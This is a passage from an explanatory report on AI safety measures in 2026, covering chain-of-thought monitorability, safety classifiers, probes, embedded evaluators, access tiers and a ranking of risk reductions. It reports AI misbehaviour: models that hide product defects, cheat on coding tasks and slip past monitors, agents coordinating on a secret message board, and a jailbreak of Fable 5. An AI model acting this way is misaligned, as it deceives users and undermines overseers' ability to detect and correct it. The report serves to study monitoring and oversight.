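| GPT-OSS-120B, which had learned to conceal product defects from customers | Deceptive replies that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with no induced fault | Accuracy in predicting unsafe replies on one benchmark | 63.8% | 74.6% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly, which saves money but made the model harder to monitor. Their method recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80 percent of the savings, but it recovered only 24 percent on competition mathematics. Performance on two standard tests stayed the same or improved, so this extra stage of training seems to have a low safety tax.

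The training also changed how the models behaved. The coding model's rate of cheating fell from 86 to 27 percent, and the customer-service model denied defects less than half as often. Longer notes don't explain most of the gains, because rewarding the models simply for writing more worked about as well only in the experiment with brief reasoning.

These results suggest that a developer can choose, within limits, how monitorable its models are. Even after training, the monitor missed more than 60 percent of the coding model's remaining cheating. Both studies used models far weaker than today's frontier models and tested them mostly on short tasks with a single answer, whereas an agent may act thousands of times over several days. Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that tried to avoid detection.

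### What safety classifiers cost

Safety classifiers check what users ask and what the model answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Because every exchange passes through them, their running cost and false alarms both matter.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first generation of classifiers added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate on real customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that the second generation added about 1 percent to compute and had a refusal rate of 0.05 percent on real traffic. In a million ordinary requests, these rates amount to about 3,800 needless refusals for the first generation and about 500 for the second.

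The saving comes mainly from checking in two stages. A detector that uses very little compute screens every exchange, and a classifier that uses more examines only the exchanges the detector flags. Suppose the detector adds 0.5 percent to the compute used for each exchange, the classifier adds 10 percent for each exchange it examines, and the detector flags one exchange in 20. The average extra compute is 0.5 + 10/20 = 1 percent.

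When dangerous requests are rare, even a classifier with a very low false alarm rate can block mostly harmless ones. If ten requests in a million are dangerous and the classifier catches them all but also blocks about 500 harmless ones, 98 percent of the requests it blocks are harmless. That may be acceptable when a refusal delays someone by a minute, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts or calling the police. The mistaken refusals probably also fall mostly on people such as virologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is meant to detect.

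With running costs at 1 percent, cost is no longer a serious argument against classifiers of this kind. Building good ones can still take time, as Anthropic's November pause in releasing new models showed. These classifiers address misuse by customers but do little about a misaligned model that the developer uses internally.

### Monitors built on internal activity

The low-compute detector in Anthropic's newer system is a probe, a small program trained on labelled examples to recognise a property in a model's internal numbers. It needs little extra compute because the model has already calculated those numbers.

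Bakker and Anwar also tested a probe, which predicted unsafe replies on the same benchmark with 71.4 percent accuracy before their training and 80.2 percent after it. An AI monitor that read the text scored 63.8 and 74.6 percent. The probe had an advantage because it had learned from examples of exactly what it had to detect. Needing such examples is also the main weakness of probes. They can detect things a model never writes down, but only if someone knows what to look for and has examples of it, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice a problem nobody had imagined.

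Other tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey explained that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting its focus from fully explaining neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic already bases monitors in its live systems on such tools. But the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a main safeguard, so nothing is ready to replace written reasoning if it keeps getting less informative.

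### What developers disclose

The public mostly has to rely on developers' own reports of how well they can monitor their models. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published up to mid-October. They chose five disclosures from a list of 21 candidates, one for each condition that monitoring a chain of thought depends on. All three companies received the same grades:

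| Condition | Disclosure | Grade for each company |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs its chain of thought for complex reasoning | Access for qualified outsiders to the raw text and to details of the architecture | Partial |
| People can read it | A score for legibility | Partial |
| It reflects the model's actual reasoning | Results from several tests of faithfulness | Partial |
| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that it misses | Partial |
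| It adds something to watching actions alone | A comparison of monitors with and without it | Full |

Davies and Bearman conclude that publishing the full set is feasible, because at least one developer has reported on each item. Their own grades only partly support this, because four of the five items have no full disclosure from any developer. A partial grade can mean that a company tested a single subject or provided summaries instead of the raw text. The companies also define and test these properties differently, so an outsider can't tell which company's models are easiest to monitor.

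Developers have reasons to withhold raw chains of thought. Rivals could train their own models on them, and they sometimes contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers.

All three companies have reported that monitoring is getting harder. OpenAI has raised concerns about Astra, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though it still found the chain of thought legible and informative. Davies and Bearman hope that publicity will give companies a reason to keep their models monitorable, but they acknowledge that OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline in monitorability and released the model anyway.

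By design, the audit does not cover whether monitors are running on all the relevant activity. Incomplete coverage was the problem before the Hugging Face break-in. A company could therefore get full marks on all five disclosures and still fail to detect a disaster.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within an AI company, with access to unreleased models, internal records and staff. Evaluators used to test mainly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. They also don't cover a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors watch every use of a model and how the company responds to an alarm.

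Procedures matter even when the model is also at fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes two of the company's own incidents to a failure of operational security, as well as to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor may accept a model's sincere but biased justification.

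In an early trial in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the AI agents they used internally. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May. Its main conclusion, as given in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. In July, OpenAI's agents were organising themselves on their secret message board. Good outside evaluators can evidently see a danger coming, but METR's warning did not prevent this one.

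#### What companies promised

In September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators employee-level access, and on 12 September Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes these commitments as covering training, evaluation and deployment. Companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, that promise is looser than Altman's because it does not specify employee-level access.

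More than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations soon signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on what would make embedded evaluators' work credible. It says that evaluators should control what they publish, and that no AI company should own them, be a significant customer of their other business or make their pay depend on their findings. The letter also asks each company to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them disagree in public.

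#### What companies have done

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations:

| Company | Evaluator | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risk assessments, which METR will publish |
| Anthropic | SecureBio and Accenture | Further evaluations |
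| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their overseers and whether anyone would detect it |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Six weeks from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal activity during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

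Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what the two chief executives promised. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment and can read raw chains of thought, including those of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. But it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant any request for more access, and can ask for non-public information to be removed from the report.

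The most serious restriction is that Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, even though most of the models behind the break-in at Hugging Face were internal-only. The complete report does go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority will see those results.

Apollo Research has somewhat different terms, which it set out alongside its publication *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but may not ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access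 During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations and is glad that OpenAI is doing this voluntarily. But he argues that the arrangement falls well short of Altman's pledge, and that Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they have not settled the details.

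Embedded evaluators are part of Amodei's plan for slowing development, but evaluators who only observe and report do not slow it themselves. Apollo warns that their work may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Giving them the power to stop a training run would solve that problem, but they would then affect speed as well.

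## Access tiers

An access tier is a group of users whom a developer allows to use a defined set of a model's capabilities. Embedded evaluators, for example, can use models that the public can't, because the developer knows who they are and they have agreed to conditions. Developers make similar arrangements with some customers. Tiers mainly defend against misuse and do little about loss of control.

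*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes the general approach, in which a developer lets people interact with an AI system at arm's length instead of giving them the software. The developer has to restrict how people use the system and stop them from modifying or reverse-engineering it to escape the restrictions. Shevlane thought this worked best through cloud services. Tiers therefore depend on closed weights, since publishing the weights in effect puts everyone in the top tier.

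### How a tier works

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules for security professionals whose work the company's safeguards would normally block. Since October the programme has had three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
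| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's security | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Suppose a small company breaks into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses. It applies for Red Team Access:

1. The company gives its legal name, address and registration number, and the applicant shows a government photo ID. The company also has to prove that it does this kind of work, for example with a professional accreditation, and confirm that it runs background checks.
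2. Approval covers work on the company's own systems. Working for clients needs a second approval, and under the usual arrangement the clients receive finished reports but never prompt the model. Extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities are forbidden in every tier.
3. Anthropic relaxes its cybersecurity safeguards for the approved testers. Its safeguards on biology stay in place.
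4. Anthropic keeps records of what the testers do, so that it can look for misuse. Some organisations have an exemption.
5. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

### Limits on users and limits on requests

A developer can limit who uses a model or what anyone may ask of it. To limit requests, the developer has to infer the user's intentions from the text. The program's author and a thief could both write, "Find the flaw in this program and show how to exploit it." An identity check provides information that the request doesn't contain. But if the developer limits only who can use the model, an approved user can ask for anything.

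OpenAI combines the two limits in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks GPT-5.5 to write an attack on a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. By default the model refuses, and may offer something safer, such as a program that checks whether a site runs the vulnerable version. For a verified user, it writes the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on. The Decoder describes three levels: the public model, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which has the fewest restrictions and is for authorised attacks. At first only vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber.

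### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

A prominent experiment with access tiers began on 7 April, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Instead, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to find and repair flaws, with up to $100 million of free usage.

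Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected other developers, some perhaps less careful, to reach similar capabilities before long, and wanted defenders to start first. By early June, Anthropic had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

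On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but classifiers checked each request. If a request seemed to involve hacking, most kinds of biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. In early data, more than 95 percent of sessions had no substitution. The other version, Claude Mythos 5, had no cybersecurity safeguards and was available only to Glasswing members.

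This arrangement restricts ordinary users much less than the April one. An accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet could not use Mythos Preview at all, but could use Fable 5 at full strength. The arrangement also depends much more on the classifiers. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards. Outsiders then spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. A universal jailbreak is a technique that bypasses the safeguards for a wide range of harmful tasks. The UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test.

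### Nineteen days without Fable

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

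The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested, even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But if the results are right, the bypass added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

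Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no specifics about its concern. The company supported a power to block unsafe releases, but only under a transparent process set out in law. It also thought recalling models over such narrow bypasses would halt nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

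Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. The suspension was meant to keep a dangerous capability from attackers, but it also kept defenders from using Mythos 5 for at least two weeks. Anthropic's older models were still available during that time.

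Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging jailbreaks. It would measure how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. With an agreed scale, a government could demand a fix for a minor jailbreak and reserve suspension for a serious one.

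### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI, the government's testing centre, then examined it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the end of the restrictions on 8 July, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly the next day.

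| Release | Who could use it | Treatment of risky cybersecurity requests |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Selected defenders | Available for defensive work |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified security professionals | Fewer refusals, depending on the level |
| Fable 5, June | Anyone | A weaker model answers |
| Mythos 5, June | Glasswing members | Safeguards lifted |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 26 June to 8 July | About 20 government-approved companies | OpenAI's usual safeguards, strengthened |

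The GPT-5.6 preview restricted access to the whole model, regardless of intended use, and the government decided who could use it. OpenAI said this was not its preferred way to release models and that the standards for such releases were unfinished. The delay gave officials time to test the model but gave defenders little time to make repairs, and most defenders weren't among the 20 companies with access.

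### Whether the head start helped defenders

Attackers need to be able to find a flaw and build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, most of them about exploits. Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

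It was less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a lot of extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Its false alarm rate seems to have been low elsewhere, partly because it can test a suspected flaw by building an exploit.

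Epoch AI's findings support withholding the model more than they support the idea that it gave defenders a unique tool. The largest advance was in building exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders mostly need to find and repair flaws, and cheaper public models could already find many of them.

The best public record of repairs covers open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for flaws found by its models up to 2 November:

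| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The reported findings include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an independent check, so some of them may not be real.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 217 repairs, or 0.6 percent of everything found, far fewer than Anthropic's 629. The security firm counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared the two counts and found that Anthropic's includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. It also noted that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

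The larger figure is the better measure of repairs, and the fairest comparison is with the number of flaws that maintainers know about. They had patched 12 percent of those flaws. In May they had patched 6 percent, or 97 of 1,596, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Repairs were slow but continued between September and November, even though VulnCheck found that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in that time. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard in September, and the dashboard had gained 208 more by November.

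Neither count includes flaws that Glasswing's partners found and quietly fixed in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Companies that own their code can fix a flaw without persuading anyone else. They may not need a restricted model to do so. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, a product based on the public Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

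VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders' head start had worked, because they would have repaired the flaws before attackers could use them.

### Why finding flaws outruns repairing them

A company can run thousands of copies of a model overnight to search for flaws, but most of the repair work still depends on people. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, check that nobody has already reported it, judge how serious it is, write a patch and make sure it breaks nothing else. In the roughly eight weeks between the September and November counts, Anthropic's models found 11,813 more possible flaws while maintainers released 208 patches, or about 57 possible flaws for every patch.

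Mistaken or exaggerated reports take up some of the maintainers' time. Garrity found that, among flaws with both ratings in the ledger, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. The longer findings wait, the more likely someone else is to report them first, and the number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, assessed a later batch of 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor ones.

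Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledged in October that human checking was the bottleneck. The new service lets maintainers request scans and sort through the results themselves. Anthropic has also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. This gets information to maintainers sooner but moves much of the checking to people who were already short of time.

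AI can write patches too, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, both with the looser safeguards for verified users, to repair six serious, complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Few patches met this standard. Some of the rest closed only part of the flaw, and others passed the tests without removing the cause. Simpler flaws may be easier to repair, but an engineer still has to check which patches work.

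Even a good patch protects only the people who install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's security fixes.

### Refusals, gatekeepers and impostors

Tiers and their safeguards turn away people with good reasons to use a model. Fable 5's safeguards affected less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but they could affect most of a biologist's sessions. Anthropic found that its models could predict how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, which is useful for designing gene therapies but might also help someone design a dangerous virus. A weaker model's answer is better than a refusal, and some of these users can regain the full capability by passing verification. But Anthropic reports that decisions on Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

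Another objection is that tiers give a few companies and governments power over everyone else's security. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large firms, and a small competitor of one of them had to wait. The government's role is also growing. It approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 and helps review every application for Specialized Access.

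Published criteria partly answer the objection. Anthropic now lists the evidence each kind of applicant needs, and a small testing firm can qualify without famous clients. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic makes that decision too. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals, which would address the objection better than a developer's promise to be fair. None of this would restrain a government that can suspend a model without explaining why, so the legal process Anthropic asked for in June matters too.

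Identity checks can also fail. A criminal might steal an approved user's account or bribe an employee, and a hostile government could register a genuine security company and wait a year before applying. Anthropic's higher tiers require phishing-resistant logins and frequent replacement of the keys that let software use an account, so a stolen key soon stops working. The company also normally keeps 30 days of records for its Mythos-class models, so it can detect a pattern across many requests. These measures probably stop more criminals than spies, but when they fail, the developer can still close the account.

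### How long a head start lasts

Tiers lose much of their value once anyone can download a model with the same capability. Anthropic wrote in June that cheap models with powerful hacking skills were "around the corner". Tiers may still serve their purpose if they last long enough for defenders to make repairs, as in Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer.

A simple model shows how long that might be. Suppose a new AI model reveals a large number of flaws, and defenders repair half of the remaining ones every *h* months. Attackers get an equally capable open model after *T* months. If the developer had released its model to everyone at once, attackers could have used each flaw from the first day until someone repaired it. With a tier, they can use only the flaws that remain after *T* months. The share of the total exposure that the tier prevents is therefore

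1 − 2^(−*T*/*h*)

| Time to repair half the flaws | Open model after 2 months | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 37% | 60% | 80% | 94% |
| 12 months | 11% | 21% | 33% | 50% |
| 24 months | 6% | 11% | 18% | 29% |

Open models were about four to seven months behind in 2026, so the two middle columns are the most realistic. A software company that repairs its own products quickly might be in the top row, while Glasswing's open-source projects are closer to the bottom. They released about 113 patches a month this autumn and still had 4,458 reported flaws unpatched in November. If they repaired 2.5 percent of the remaining flaws each month, halving the backlog would take a little over two years.

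The formula assumes that the defenders inside the tier make repairs as fast as everyone would after a public release, so a tier that leaves out many maintainers does worse than the table shows. The formula also assumes that attackers cannot exploit the flaws until the open model arrives, although they already have weaker models and can sometimes get past a closed model's safeguards.

Because the result depends only on *T*/*h*, repairing flaws twice as fast has the same effect as keeping the capability from attackers for twice as long. Developers have little control over when someone else publishes an open model, but they can pay for repairs. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers, partly to patch flaws in widely used projects. Credits pay for computing, so they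 will shorten the queue only if they reduce the human work each repair requires.

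## Which choices matter most for risk

A developer with a small safety team, or a legislature with time for one AI bill, can't give all six choices equal attention. Ranking the choices by how much risk they remove would help, but no single ranking is right for every purpose.

### What a ranking needs

A useful ranking specifies a kind of harm, a level of capability, a baseline for comparison and the options that the decision-maker really has.

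Anyone ranking these choices by risk may have to consider concentration of power as well as misuse and loss of control. Concentration of power means that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes one way this could happen. Governments and employers depend on people's work and consent, which gives strikes, elections and consumer choice some force. If AI can do the work, those checks may weaken.

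A model's level of capability matters because a precaution can't prevent harm the model is unable to contribute to. If a model can provide no more virology than a school textbook, checking its users' identities won't stop a biological attack. The baseline matters too. The marginal-risk test for open weights, for example, counts only the risk that releasing them adds to the risk from existing technology.

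Different decision-makers also have different options. A bank that buys an agent can decide what the agent may do and which of the bank's systems it can reach, but can't change the agent's architecture. A legislature can regulate future releases but can't recall weights already on thousands of hard drives.

Which choices matter most depends on the harm being considered, even when the capability, baseline and options are fixed. For example, access tiers reduce misuse but not loss of control, and publishing weights makes misuse easier but spreads power more widely.

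Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six catastrophic risks along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether a person or an AI system causes it. For intentional harm, Chin's suggested measures include identity checks and stronger security for models. For harm caused by the AI system itself, they include building systems that don't pursue goals and making agents' activities more visible. The two lists have little in common, so a government that wanted to prevent both kinds of harm would have to decide how much it cares about each, which no experiment can settle.

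### How good the evidence is

The evidence on the six choices consists of incidents, controlled experiments, expert surveys and arguments.

The Hugging Face break-in shows that agents with loose permissions can organise an attack outside a laboratory, but a single incident can't establish how often this would happen or how much it would have helped to tighten permissions. Controlled experiments are better at isolating causes because researchers can change one thing at a time, though many use small models or artificial tasks. Surveys can cover measures that nobody has tried, but they only record what people believe. Claims about systems that do not exist yet rest mostly on argument.

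Forecasts of biological risk offer a rare check on how well experts foresee what AI will do. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent a year, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most participants did not expect AI to do this until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

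Later, forecasters tried to predict the result of a randomised trial that tested whether language models improve people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, were more accurate than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak after seeing the result. These cases are a reason to give experiments more weight than expert opinion when the two disagree.

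### What experts recommend

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, invited 303 experts to judge 27 safety measures, and 76 completed the survey. The experts considered four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and discrimination. These measures did best overall:

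| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before deployment | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before deployment | 62–87% |

When the experts chose the best combination of ten measures, almost two thirds included independent audits. Identity checks on users did relatively badly, and 9 percent of experts thought robust checks were not yet technically feasible, the highest figure for any measure.

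The results support monitoring, especially by outsiders, but we can't use them to rank the six choices. Loss of control was not among the four risks, and none of the listed measures would have restricted architectures or banned the publication of weights. The experts also had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator supervised them. Uuk and colleagues did not fully consider costs, and only 8 percent of the respondents worked in industry. The survey took place when GPT-4o was a leading model. *Expert Survey* (2025) covered research priorities instead of policies, and its respondents ranked forecasting AI capabilities first.

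A larger survey is more recent but less specific about remedies. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks over the next five years. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, with and without "pragmatic mitigations":

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
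| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |

The experts evidently think that cost-effective measures could remove a large part of the risk. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not specify the measures, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. Some may have imagined slower development. The estimates therefore can't show how much any of the six choices would reduce the risk.

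Williams and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of particular choices. The median expert put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if developers also had to keep their weights closed and guard against jailbreaks, and sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about 90 percent of the increase over the 0.3 percent baseline. Part of that reduction comes from DNA screening, which is not a choice about AI.

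### Where each choice acts

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace how AI could contribute to human extinction or another permanent catastrophe. They treat misaligned AI, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure separately, because each can cause harm in a different way. For misaligned AI, they examine five properties of a system:

- **Capability:** what it can do.
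- **Autonomy:** how far it can act without human intervention.
- **External access:** the tools, accounts and people through which it can affect the world.
- **Persistence:** how long its activity continues, for example through stored memory or scheduled tasks.
- **Strategic competence:** how well it anticipates opposition and adapts.

The danger also depends on how far the system departs from its intended objectives and how weak the safeguards are. The six choices affect different parts of this picture:

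| Choice | What it mainly changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Safeguards | Unreadable reasoning makes a harmful plan harder to detect |
| Openness | Safeguards and persistence | Nobody can shut down every copy of a published model |
| Agent autonomy | Autonomy and persistence | An approval step interrupts a long run |
| Deployment surface | External access | An agent on a separate network can't reach the power grid |
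| Monitoring | Safeguards | An alert lets staff stop an agent |
| Access tiers | Who can use the capability | A criminal can't get an account |

Limits on autonomy and external access can still help when a monitor fails, but readable reasoning and a monitor that reads it provide much of the same protection as each other.

Sienicki and Sienicki assign no numbers to these properties and warn against treating them as a checklist in which every item must be present. A system without persistence can still do lasting damage with a single action, and a system with narrow abilities can be dangerous if it controls something important. Misuse requires little autonomy, since a person can supply the goal and approve every step.

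### Six choices and three harms

For each choice, the next table gives estimates of how much the safer option (World A) would reduce each harm compared with the World B option. The estimates assume a frontier model of late 2026 and a developer that is free to choose. The words in brackets grade the evidence. "Moderate" means at least one directly relevant incident or controlled experiment supports the estimate, "weak" means the evidence is indirect, and "argument" means the estimate rests on reasoning alone.

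| Safer option | Misuse | Loss of control | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable reasoning | Small reduction (weak) | Large reduction (moderate) | Little effect (argument) |
| Closed weights | Large reduction if no similar open model exists (moderate) | Some reduction (argument) | Increase (argument) |
| Limits on autonomy | Small reduction (weak) | Large reduction (moderate) | Some reduction (argument) |
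| Small deployment surface | Some reduction (weak) | Large reduction (moderate) | Depends on who keeps access (argument) |
| Monitoring | Large reduction with closed weights (moderate) | Large reduction (moderate) | Depends on who watches whom (argument) |
| Access tiers | Some reduction, for a limited time (moderate) | Little effect (argument) | Increase (weak) |

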